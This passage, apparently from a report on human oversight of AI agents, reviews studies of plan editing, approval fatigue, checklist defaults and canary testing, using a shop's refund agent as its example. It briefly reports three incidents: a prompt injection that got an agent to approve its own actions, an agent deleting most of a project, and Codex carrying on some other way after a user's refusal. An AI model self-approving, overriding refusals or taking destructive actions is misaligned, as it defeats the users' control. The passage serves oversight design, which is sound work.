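The size of the effect can be put into a rough formula. A checkpoint is worth having when

$$q \cdot d \cdot L > c$$

Here $q$ is the chance that something is wrong, $d$ is the chance that the user notices it at the checkpoint, $L$ is the loss that noticing it would prevent, and $c$ is the cost of the interruption. If there is a 5% chance that the whole batch of refunds is wrong, and the owner would notice half the time, the checkpoint saves $46.50 on average, which easily covers the cost of a few minutes of reading. If a wrong message to the finance channel costs $5 to sort out, a checkpoint there saves about 13 cents at the same probabilities.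 If Turan's model is roughly right, each extra prompt also lowers $d$ for later ones.

Here is the rule applied to the shop's plan, with the archiving limited to paid requests:

| Step | Can the shop undo it? | What becomes known only during the run | Checkpoint before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read | Nothing to undo | What customers are asking for | No |
| 2. Check | Nothing to undo | Which requests pass | No |
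| 3. Refund | Only briefly, if at all | The 31 names and the total | Yes |
| 4. Email | No | The recipients, who are the same 31 people | No, the owner has just seen the names |
| 5. Post total | Mostly, with a correction | The total | No |
| 6. Archive | Yes | Which requests the shop has paid | No |

Step 4 needs its own checkpoint unless the owner approved the wording with the list. If the model writes a different email to each customer, the wording also isn't known until the run. In that case, the agent should draft the emails before the checkpoint so the owner can review the names and drafts together.

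The owner also needs something to judge the 31 names by. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) lists "an independent basis for judgment" as one requirement for oversight during a run. This checkpoint could link each name to the order record, since the agent's own summary would repeat any mistake it made in the check.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends pausing only the actions that depend on the action awaiting approval, so the agent could draft replies to the nine customers whose requests failed while it waits.

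A checkpoint can also be conditional. When approving the list, the owner might allow up to 35 refunds of $60, so that the run stops only if more requests pass the check in step 2. This suits a shop that clears a similar backlog every week and trusts that check. The Singapore Consensus supports relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, but a few good weeks are weak evidence. An agent that made a mistake in a quarter of its runs would still have about a 6% chance of completing ten in a row without one. The owner should therefore raise the limit slowly and keep the total below what the shop could afford to lose.

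## Whether editing plans improves results

The largest direct test of whether people's edits improve an agent's plan is *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), which had 248 participants. A few of them repaired one faulty plan, but others damaged plans that had nothing wrong with them. Results are more encouraging in studies where users know something the agent doesn't, but none of those studies isolates the effect of the edits.

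### Six plans and four groups

The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website for paid studies. Each person worked with a simulated assistant on six everyday tasks, including exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model that was already old when the study came out.

The assistant first wrote a plan and then carried it out. To separate the two stages, the researchers formed four groups:

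- 63 people left both stages to the agent.
- 64 people supervised only the execution.
- 61 people edited only the plan.
- 60 people did both.

People who edited plans could add a step, delete one, rewrite its text or split it in two. The paper describes no checkboxes and no way to reorder steps by dragging them. Some participants asked for drag-and-drop and an undo button. People who supervised execution saw each tool call before it ran. They could approve it, send feedback, or choose a different action and fill in its values themselves.

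Editing the plan was harder than it looks because the agent turned each main step into exactly one tool call. If a step described two actions, the agent could leave one out. A tutorial explained this rule, and a button opened a list of the available tools and the values each one required.

Three of the six plans were flawed at the start:

- The currency plan put two transactions, buying 10,000 euros and selling 5,000 dollars, into one step. The user had to split it.
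- The credit card plan lacked a step to look up the full card number, because the request gave only the last five digits.
- The plan for booking a TV repair ended with an extra step that matched none of the agent's tools. The user could delete it.

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Between them, they used the delete button 394 times, the add button 183 times and the split button 126 times.

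### What the edits did

The researchers graded every plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether each run produced the right result. In the quality column, the second number is for people who only edited the plan, and the third is for people who did both.

| Task | Plan quality: unedited, then after editing | Correct, agent alone | Correct, supervised execution only | Correct, edited plan only | Correct, did both |
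|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency (flawed) | 2.0, then 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card (flawed) | 3.0, then 2.9 and 2.9 | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair (flawed) | 3.0, then 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarms (perfect) | 5.0, then 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Flights (perfect) | 5.0, then 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan (perfect) | 5.0, then 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
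| Average | 3.8, then 3.6 and 3.7 | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Editing the plan had a statistically significant effect on the final result in only two tasks, improving it in one and worsening it in the other. In the currency task, the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars unless someone split the step. A complete repair would raise a plan's quality from 2 to 5. The average rose to about 2.35, as expected if roughly one person in nine repaired the plan and the rest did not improve it.

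In the alarm task, the plan was perfect and participants' edits made it worse. The researchers don't say which edits were responsible, but the plan's wording suggests one possibility. Its first detail line was "Get the alarm setting information", followed in brackets by the time and the days. The next line was "Set the alarm". A participant could easily have deleted the first line as padding, and lost the time and days as a result. One participant complained that the plans were far too detailed.

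People who also supervised the agent's execution damaged the alarm plan less, perhaps because checking its actions in earlier tasks had taught them how it used each line of a plan.

Editing a plan can't fix mistakes the agent makes while carrying it out. In the Japan trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who supervised the execution could correct this choice, which significantly raised the share of correct results, from 6% to 23%.

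The four groups did about equally well. Their averages ranged from 47% for people who only edited the plan to 56% for those who did both, and the differences weren't significant.

The table weakly suggests that editing plans and supervising their execution work better together. Among people who supervised the execution, those who could also edit the plans did about nine points better on the three flawed plans and three points worse on the three perfect ones. Among people who left the execution to the agent, those who could edit did about three points worse on the flawed plans and ten points worse on the perfect ones. The researchers didn't test these comparisons, so the differences may be due to chance. But they make sense, because someone who breaks a plan while editing it can still fix the problem when they see the resulting tool call.

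People who edited plans reported significantly more mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and they were less confident in the plans.

### People trusted good and bad plans alike

After the planning stage, each person said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. The researchers then scored whether that trust was "calibrated", meaning that it fitted the quality of the plan, $Q$:

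$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the person trusted the plan and } Q = 5 \\ 1 & \text{if the person distrusted the plan and } Q < 5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

On the three tasks with flawed plans, each group's average score was between 0.03 and 0.27, so most people trusted plans they should have doubted. On the other three tasks, the averages were between 0.75 and 0.97. Being able to edit the plan didn't improve the scores, and it significantly lowered them in the alarm task.

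In the group that left everything to the agent, people trusted the flawed plans 86% of the time on average and the perfect ones 87% of the time. Trusting a good plan counted as correct, so the high scores on good plans don't show that people recognized quality.

The measure counts anyone who trusted the credit card plan as wrong because the plan lacked a step, which is harsh given that the agent working alone still got the right result 78% of the time. The currency plan is a clearer case because it never worked unless someone edited it. Of the people who couldn't edit it, 89% in one group and 80% in the other trusted it.

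The quality of the plans is also hard to separate from the subject of the tasks. All three flawed plans were for tasks that people in a pilot study had rated as riskier, and all three perfect plans were for the safer ones. People would probably look harder at a plan that moves thousands of dollars, but any extra scrutiny didn't help them find the flaws.

The researchers suspect that the plans were convincing because they were neatly organized and covered most of the request. One participant found planning very hard and mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

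### What a stronger model would change

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with a stronger model. Some of the results clearly depend on the old model. Even when the plan was perfect, the agent got 235 of 717 tasks wrong, and nearly all of these failures involved a wrong value in a tool call or no valid call. Current models make such mistakes far less often and would probably choose the right itinerary for Japan.

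The currency flaw came as much from the system's design as from the model. An agent that can make several tool calls within one step, like the shop's, would have bought the euros and sold the dollars without any edit to the plan.

A stronger model might also undo some of the damage from bad edits. If a user deleted the line with the alarm times, the model could recover the times from the original request. But this works only if the agent is allowed to fill gaps in the plan. Software that restricts the agent to the approved list, as the shop needs for its refunds, also makes it follow the user's mistakes. Checking edits before the run is therefore more important when enforcement is stricter.

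People's tendency to trust a tidy plan has less to do with the model. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate a computer, found that people missed small but important errors when reading a long list of the agent's steps. More controls aren't an obvious remedy, since AMBIPOM's extra editing tools didn't lead to better plans. Better information may help more. In the Cumulative Consent Ledger study, people approved fewer unsafe actions when they saw exact values and earlier events.

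A stronger model could even make the problem worse. Its plans would contain fewer flaws, but those flaws would probably be subtler, and the user would have seen many good plans in a row before getting a bad one.

Supervising the execution still seems useful with better models. *LongCLI-Bench* (2026) tested coding agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both much stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo. Letting the agent ask a person for help during the run generally led to better results than giving it key plans before it started, because a fixed plan can't anticipate every problem. With Claude Code, the plan still saved people some work, reducing the average number of interventions from 2.4 to 2.1.

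For the shop, such help can only supplement the plan, because the owner has to catch a wrong refund before it goes out.

### What Magentic-UI was meant to improve

In the 248-person experiment, the researchers wrote the requests. The participants had no wishes of their own, and everything they needed to know was on the screen. The experiment therefore tested whether people could find technical flaws in a plan. It left out the main reason the shop's owner would edit one, which is to add something the agent doesn't know.

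Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype for web tasks, comes closer to that situation. Mozannar and colleagues expected four benefits from letting the user and the agent work on a plan together:

- The plan can reveal that the agent has misunderstood an unclear request.
- The user can add knowledge about how to do the task, as with the laptop charger that only microsoft.com officially sells.
- The user may simply be better at planning in some fields.
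- Once the user knows the plan, they can watch the agent less closely.

Each step in Magentic-UI has a title, a description and the name of the agent that will carry it out. The user can edit the steps directly or ask for changes in a message. In either case, the lead agent, which is a model, then writes an updated plan, and the run starts only after the user accepts it.

Magentic-UI also requires users to approve some individual actions. Its developers label each kind of action by whether it can be undone. Uploading a file always requires approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button might do anything from opening a menu to buying a pizza, so a second model checks whether each click needs approval.

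These approvals need protection from the agent. When Mozannar and colleagues switched off the system's safeguards, hidden instructions on a web page could get the agent to log in to its own interface and approve its own actions. With the safeguards on, none of their 24 attack scenarios worked.

### A simulated user with inside knowledge

To measure the value of human help, Mozannar and colleagues had a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a test for AI assistants that often requires web searches and reading files. Working alone, Magentic-UI answered 30.3% correctly. They then tried two kinds of simulated user:

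| Simulated user | Correct answers | Questions on which the agent asked for help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3% | None |
| A stronger model, without extra information | 42.6% | 4.3% |
| The same model as the agents, with information about the task | 51.9% | 10% |

The more knowledgeable user helped more than the more intelligent one, which supports the idea that users are most useful when they know something the agent doesn't. But the extra information was unusually good, because it included a human-written plan for solving the question, and these plans often contained the answer. The simulated user had instructions not to reveal the answer, but still did so in 6% of the tasks where the agent gave a final answer.

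It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from changing plans, because the researchers don't report how much each kind of help contributed. The simulated user could comment on the plan, help when the agent got stuck, and give its own answer if the agent produced none. With the knowledgeable user, this last kind of help decided the answer in 18% of tasks. Crediting the checklist for those answers would be like crediting it for a refund that the shop owner made by hand.

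Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time. But real users also overlook mistakes, and few have a written solution to the task. A busy shop owner might therefore help less than the simulated user did.

### Twelve people with preferences of their own

Mozannar and colleagues also watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour. Each person ran three tasks at once: ordering a Hawaiian pizza, collecting tuna recipes from a website, and working out whether annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium would save a family money.

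People often edited the plan before the run, usually to add a preference. They found it easy to say what they wanted changed, and one called the shared planning their favorite part of the interface. A plan can also be missing a fact. In one session of the aquarium task, the agent assumed the user didn't live in Washington State and looked up prices on that basis. The user could correct this immediately, while even a perfect model would have had to ask or guess where the user lived.

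The edits didn't always take effect. Several participants felt that the agent followed their plans faithfully, but three were disappointed that it hadn't included their changes. Ten people also tried to change the plan during the run, with mixed success. One of them complained that the agent seemed to have "a set idea of what it wanted to do".

Some people found the approvals excessive. Half of the participants thought the agent didn't need approval to add an item to a shopping cart. Three objected to having to approve a new plan after requesting the change themselves. That second approval is annoying when the new plan matches the request, but it is the user's only chance to notice a misunderstanding.

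The study can't show whether the edits led to better results because it had no comparison group and no scores for the finished tasks. Success is also harder to define when an edit expresses a preference, such as extra pineapple, because the result is better only because that person wanted it.

### When an edit helps and when it hurts

The two kinds of study are fairly consistent with each other. Edits are likely to help when the user adds a preference or fact that the agent lacks, and likely to hurt when the user has to guess what the agent's tools need.

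*Atria Dawn* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a later survey of people who work with agents. Participants recalled the most serious difficulty in each of their tasks. In the 588 tasks with a recorded difficulty, they most often responded by adding context or clarifying the requirements (35.2%), or by diagnosing the problem or changing the method (34.7%). They edited part of the work themselves in only 3.2%. The figures rely on memory and cover more than plans, but they suggest that people mostly help by giving the agent information or direction and letting it make the changes.

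The second most common response is that technical help can be valuable too. An experienced programmer may well know a better way to fix a bug than the agent does. The experiment's 248 participants had no such expertise with the agent's tools beyond a short tutorial.

In the shop, the owner might know that one of the 31 customers has already accepted a replacement jacket. Removing that customer from step 3 is a good edit, but if the agreement happened by phone, even a highly skilled agent couldn't have known to make it.

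But the owner might think "$60 each" is obvious and delete it from the step to shorten the line. If that also removes the amount from the tool call, Stripe refunds each customer's whole payment. This is the same kind of mistake as deleting the line with the alarm times. The owner knows how much to refund but doesn't know the payment system's default.

The value of technical edits also depends on how often the agent's plans are wrong. Let $f$ be the share of flawed plans, $r$ the average rise in the success rate when people edit a flawed plan, and $b$ the average fall when they edit a good one. If all mistakes are equally serious, editing helps on average when

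$$f \cdot r > (1 - f) \cdot b$$

In the currency task, editing raised the success rate from zero to about 12%. In the alarm task, it lowered the rate from about 92% to 79%. With these changes as $r$ and $b$, editing would improve overall results only if more than about half of all plans were flawed. Two tasks are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the formula implies that if agents improve until only one plan in ten is flawed, editing has to help a flawed plan more than nine times as much as it hurts a good one.

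Editing can still help when the agent is good, because a plan can fit the request perfectly as written and still be wrong for the person who wrote it, like the aquarium prices for someone from out of state. Better models will produce plans with fewer technical flaws, but they won't have access to information that nobody recorded, such as what was said in a phone call. The edits worth making will therefore increasingly be those that add information.

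### Making good edits easier

The simplest way for an agent to get a missing fact is to ask the user. The spreadsheet agent studied in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) asks clarifying questions before it proposes a plan. The shop's agent could likewise ask whether any of the customers have already received a replacement. The owner could answer in a few words instead of finding the right line of the plan and working out how to change it.

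The questions should be about things the user is likely to know. If asked which refund tool to use, the owner would just be guessing again.

When the user edits a step, the software should show what the edit will do. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest displaying the predicted action next to each step during planning. In the currency task, the user would have seen one purchase and no sale, which is much easier to spot than a missing division between two steps. The shop owner who deleted "$60 each" would see the line change to "Refund the full payment".

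The researchers also suggest having the agent simulate the whole task, so the user can see the result before deciding whether to change the plan. Many people seem to prefer judging results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), an AI system gave people a plan for a piece of writing along with a draft. Of the 12 people interviewed, five focused on the draft first, four started with the plan, and three mostly used the plan for reference.

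The shop owner already gets this kind of preview from the statement of combined effects. A full simulation could show more, but it might not predict that a customer's card account is closed.

An undo button would make it safer to experiment, and users who don't need it could ignore it. The software should also keep the agent's original version of each edited step, in case the user later wonders why a line that seemed unnecessary was there.

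### Reordering on its own

Nobody appears to have tested whether people improve plans just by reordering the steps. Participants in the 248-person experiment had no direct way to reorder them, and studies of plan-editing tools that allow reordering haven't measured its effect separately.

The closest evidence comes from the coding experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which the researchers, not the users, moved the bug fix ahead of the test. DeepSeek-V3 at first seemed to benefit slightly, fixing 196 bugs instead of 191. After the researchers accounted for random variation between runs, its success rate was 38% with the new order and 38.3% with the old one. Two other models did moderately worse with the new order.

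Removing a useful step did more harm than reordering steps. Liu and colleagues concluded that an incomplete plan can be worse for an agent than no plan. If the same holds for edits by users, carelessly deleting a step is riskier than carelessly moving one, at least when the agent can ignore a bad order. If the agent must follow the order, a bad one can be just as harmful.

An experiment on reordering would also need to measure more than whether the agent finishes the task. If the owner moves the finance message above the refunds and finance has no objection, the shop issues the same 31 refunds. An experiment that scored only the final result would show no benefit from the edit.

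## Why approval becomes a habit and what prevents it

If the shop's agent clears a backlog every Monday, the owner will probably read the first few plans closely. After twenty good ones in a row, reading the next hardly seems worth the time, an effect called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two ways users of its coding agent avoid constant permission prompts. They can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, or turn the prompts off, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations.

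Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, can affect the first plan a user sees. In the 248-person experiment, most people trusted flawed plans, though each saw only six plans. Sending fewer requests therefore helps with fatigue, but the owner may still approve the one remaining plan without checking it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a related bias called anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. The paper also cites the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that operators get less practice as machines do more, and so are least prepared when the machine fails. An owner who hasn't handled a refund personally for a year may no longer notice that $60 is too much for a scarf. The paper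 concludes that "oversight degrades the overseer", but it is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from self-reports or from other uses of AI, such as writing essays.

### What people do with approval requests

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyzed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026, and found that failures in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what a command would do. A few reports had both problems. One user of the code editor Cursor turned off its delete protection so the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

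These numbers don't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely publish reports about runs that went well. The causes also overlap. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports, and weaknesses in the software around the model contributed to 218, so more careful users would have prevented only some of the damage.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third admitted to becoming less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first, but the requests all looked alike: "So after that, I stopped caring".

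About three-quarters of respondents said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) casts doubt on this. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks with the agent, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

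Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment and had no files of their own to lose, so developers at their own computers may do better. Still, the gap is large, and in about one session in ten neither the person nor the reviewer caught the command.

The same announcement reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented. The second figure is more encouraging for checklists, since people seem to consider a plan more carefully than another command in a long series. But users can also reject a plan just to ask for a change, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected or approved plans had something wrong with them.

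### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Users who tire of approval prompts can supervise by interrupting the agent instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from about 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

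Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing how they oversee the agent, from approving each action to letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but part of the increase may be automatic, because users who have turned off the prompts can object only by interrupting. The figures also don't show whether the interruptions caught serious mistakes. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who reach 750 sessions are also probably not typical users.

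Watching an agent and interrupting it suits work that people can undo. Claude estimated that only 0.8% of the tool calls on Anthropic's public API were irreversible, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. A much higher share of the actions in the shop's plan are irreversible. If the owner sees the mistake during the twelfth refund and stops the agent, the money for the other 19 customers stays in the account, but the first 12 refunds are gone.

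### Checking without finding the mistake

People can also stay busy and still miss a defect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it had a visible fault that made the automatic checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that broke one written requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

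Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in their work at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, people did at least one check beyond the required one, so laziness doesn't explain these failures. But in 23 of those 65 cases, the extra checks were all general ones, such as rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent to look over its own code. In 35 cases, a check produced evidence that could expose the defect. People recognized the defect in 30 of these, though they didn't always manage to fix it, and overlooked the evidence in the other five.

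For example, in one task the code had to add up a customer's charges and subtract any refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example might not reveal the bug, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

The shop's owner faces the same choice when reading a plan. A general check of the six lines for anything odd can easily miss "Archive the requests", because that line doesn't look odd. Asking "What happens to the nine customers we haven't answered?" reveals the mistake.

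The participants wore smart glasses that tracked their eyes, but their eye movements didn't reliably predict who would catch a defect. Overall, people's eyes paused on fewer points per minute when they caught one, but the pattern was reversed among the 16 people who caught one defect and missed another. Time was a better sign. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they didn't, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. A product that tried to detect careless approval from eye movements would probably make many mistakes.

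A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in that second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. The effect of feedback may have lasted longer. After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. Some of that improvement could be due to practice.

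### When every box starts ticked

Checklists add their own problem because most agents that show one include every step unless the user removes it. A user who presses the approve button without editing the list therefore approves every step. With per-action approval, an action the user ignores doesn't happen.

People tend to keep whatever option is already selected, which is known as the default effect. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Johnson and Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. The share who agreed was 42% when "not a donor" was preselected but could be changed, 82% when "donor" was preselected, and 79% when people had to choose with nothing selected. Johnson and Goldstein suggested that changing a default takes effort and that people may read it as a recommendation.

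Both explanations fit a checklist. Unticking a step takes thought about what else depends on it, and the tick comes from the agent that wrote the plan, so the default effect and automation bias would both make users more likely to leave the step ticked. But the experiment concerned a hypothetical choice about organ donation, and nobody appears to have tested pre-ticked steps in an agent's plan.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not sufficient consent to cookies (*Storing cookies requires internet users' active consent*, 2019). The case concerned Planet49, a German company whose online promotional games showed entrants a pre-ticked box allowing cookies to collect information for advertising. Etteldorf (2019), in *Users must actively consent to cookies*, explains that people must consent clearly and unambiguously, in relation to the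 specific circumstances, and with the necessary information.

The ruling concerns data protection and doesn't decide whether an agent may issue a refund because a box was ticked, but it deals with the same problem. A pre-ticked box left unchanged looks the same whether the user agreed to the step or never noticed it, so a log entry of "owner approved step 3" is weak evidence that the owner decided anything about step 3.

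### Controls that make the user decide

Mitchell and colleagues list ways to keep reviewers thinking. Some require more effort at important moments, for example by having reviewers record their own view before they see the agent's. Others save reviewers' attention by leaving them fewer decisions. Several can be applied to a checklist, though most of the evidence comes from other settings.

The most direct way to fix the default problem is to leave irreversible steps unticked, so that they run only if the user selects them. In the shop, those are the refunds and the emails. Steps 4, 5 and 6 all need the refunds, so if the software treated the empty box as a removal, the owner would open the plan and find half of it broken. The software should instead show those three steps as "waiting for step 3". With the boxes empty by default, the owner may overlook one, press the button and leave 31 people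 waiting for their money, so the button should read "Start without refunds". A "tick all" shortcut would bring the original problem back.

For the value that matters most, the agent can leave a blank:

> Refund each of the 31 customers:
>
> $60, the price of the jacket
>
> the full order
>
> another amount

The owner can't answer this by pressing "approve". Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest offering alternatives at consequential points instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. They also acknowledge early evidence that users dislike systems that reduce overreliance. A blank can also cause errors, and one wrong choice here affects all 31 customers. A blank makes sense only for things the user knows better than the agent, such as what the shop promised. Asking the owner to type an account number from memory would probably do more harm than good.

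Attention also depends on where a step appears. Testers in Anthropic's experiment caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, and Turan models reviewers as tiring in the same way. The steps that move money should therefore come first on the screen. But users read a numbered list as the order of execution, so if the refunds moved to the top, the owner might think the agent would pay people before checking their orders. A separate panel headed "Needs your decision" avoids this, provided each step keeps its number. Anything outside the panel looks safe, though, so if the software fails to recognize that archiving can bury a complaint, the owner may never look at step 6.

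The owner can also set limits before seeing the plan. The software might ask how many refunds the owner expects and the most they should cost. If the owner answers "about 20" and "$1,500", a plan for 31 refunds and $1,860 stands out. An owner who saw the plan first might have found 31 reasonable. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this order because it prevents anchoring and leaves a record for later review. The question should ask for a number, because otherwise owners may put off the decision. In Yan's experiment, nearly all of the people who set rules in advance chose "ask" for spending money. Answering the question takes time before every run, though, and an owner who doesn't know the size of the backlog will trigger false alarms or learn to type a very large number.

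Routine steps don't need a decision from the user. The shop's first two steps only read, so they could appear in gray with no box and a small control for removing them. How well this works depends on how accurately the software recognizes routine steps. Yan also built a program in which a model sorted tools by their consequences, and tested it with simulated rules that each blocked one kind of action. The program failed to stop 14% of the tools that should have been blocked and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending uncertain cases to the user lowered the share of missed tools to 11% but raised the share wrongly stopped to 7%. The program had assigned high confidence to many of its mistakes. A shop with a dozen tools would do better to have a person label them once.

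Refusing should take no more effort than approving. In some of the products described earlier, the user can approve a plan with one click but has to write a new prompt to refuse it, so a tired user will approve. Each step should have its own "skip" control, next to the tick and the same size, with any explanation optional. The software also has to make clear what a refusal covers. One practitioner in Salerno and colleagues' study refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on some other way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusal. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. If the owner skips the bank transfer to one customer, the choices could be "Don't make this transfer" and "Don't pay anyone by bank transfer". This adds a second decision to each refusal, so it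 is best kept for steps where the agent could plausibly find another route.

Finally, the software can make actions reversible, so that less depends on the approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less often.

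Staging can't make an agent unread a password, so YoloFS still asks before the agent opens sensitive files. Staging also moves the review to the end, where a user may accept a long list of changes as carelessly as they would a plan. The shop could hold its emails in an outbox for an hour, but it can't hold back refunds once Stripe has them, so the owner's decision matters most for the refunds.

### Does friction become a habit too?

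All the controls that add effort could lose their effect over time. If the owner ticks the refund box every Monday, the extra tick soon becomes part of the routine. Salerno and colleagues compare the decline they found with earlier research on security warnings, which people stop noticing after enough repetition. The brief alertness reported in *Looks Fine to Me* also suggests that the effect fades.

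Too many approval requests can also lead people to turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed.

The objection applies to any control that requires the same action each time. It is weaker when the correct answer changes from week to week. The owner can tick a box without reading, but if they enter the expected number of refunds by reflex, the mismatch will show. The effort required can also depend on how unusual the plan is. If the last four backlogs each led to between six and ten refunds, a plan with eight could need one click. For a plan with 31, the checklist could display that number and prompt the owner to open the list of names.

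Even then, the owner will have bad days. Mitchell and colleagues point out that some protections don't rely on the reviewer's judgment at the time, such as breaks, rotating reviewers, later audits, and keeping approval away from anyone who benefits from it. In a larger shop, an employee whose bonus depends on closing requests shouldn't approve step 6. These measures take staff time, and an owner who is the only reviewer can't rotate with anyone. A fixed spending cap and a delay on outgoing emails will probably help that owner more than another question.

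### Why a high approval rate shows nothing

A product team might take a 97% approval rate as a sign that users like the plans, or as a sign that nobody reads them. The rate can't settle which. Let $f$ be the share of plans with a serious flaw, $u$ the unsafe approval rate, and $g$ the share of good plans that users approve. The overall approval rate is then:

$$A = f \cdot u + (1 - f) \cdot g$$

Suppose one plan in a hundred is flawed. A careful user who refuses every flawed plan and approves 98% of the good ones has an approval rate of 97%. A careless user who approves 97% of plans without looking at any of them has the same approval rate, but approves about ten flawed plans in every 1,000.

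Treating past approvals as instructions for the future is also risky. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system that learns from it could automate decisions the user never really made. Mitchell and colleagues fear a worse effect if developers train models on approvals. Tired users approve plans that are confidently worded and easy to skim, so training would favor such plans whether or not they were correct, and the approval rate would rise as reviewing got worse.

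### A test with planted errors

To find out whether users are reading, a team can plant known errors in harmless plans and see who catches them. Mitchell and colleagues call these errors canaries. For a product like the shop's, the test could run as follows:

1. Collect ordinary plans and have someone who knows the work confirm that they are sound.
2. Make a second version of some of them with one realistic error, such as an extra zero in an amount, a customer listed twice, an outside recipient, or a deletion without its backup.
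3. Give each person a long series of plans, almost all of them sound. Put one error among the first ten and another among the last ten, and vary which error comes first.
4. Make sure that nothing runs. In Anthropic's experiment, only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.
5. Record each decision, the time it took and every edit.
6. Tell people afterwards what they missed.

For each plan with a planted error, other participants should see the same plan without the error. The team can then report the unsafe approval rate next to the approval rate for legitimate plans. Yan's experiment shows why a test needs several kinds of error. Among people who approved every action individually, 88% let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21% let it announce publicly that they were traveling.

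Varying the order of the errors matters because some are much harder to find than others. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed the easiest silent defect 75% of the time and the hardest one 8% of the time. If the hard errors all came late, the team would mistake their difficulty for fatigue.

The edits need grading as well as counting. An owner who limits step 6 to the 31 paid requests has fixed the planted error. Deleting step 6 also saves the nine unanswered requests but leaves the paid ones in the inbox. An owner who rewords the email but leaves step 6 unchanged has made an edit without catching the error.

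Review time is a useful warning sign but a poor measure on its own, because people also get faster as they learn. Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that don't get longer when plans get more complicated.

A good test needs many participants because errors have to be as rare as they would be at work. If each person sees only one error, a team would need about 350 people per version of the screen to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the unsafe approval rate from 40% to 30%. A small team could plant more errors and accept that its users will look more careful than they really are.

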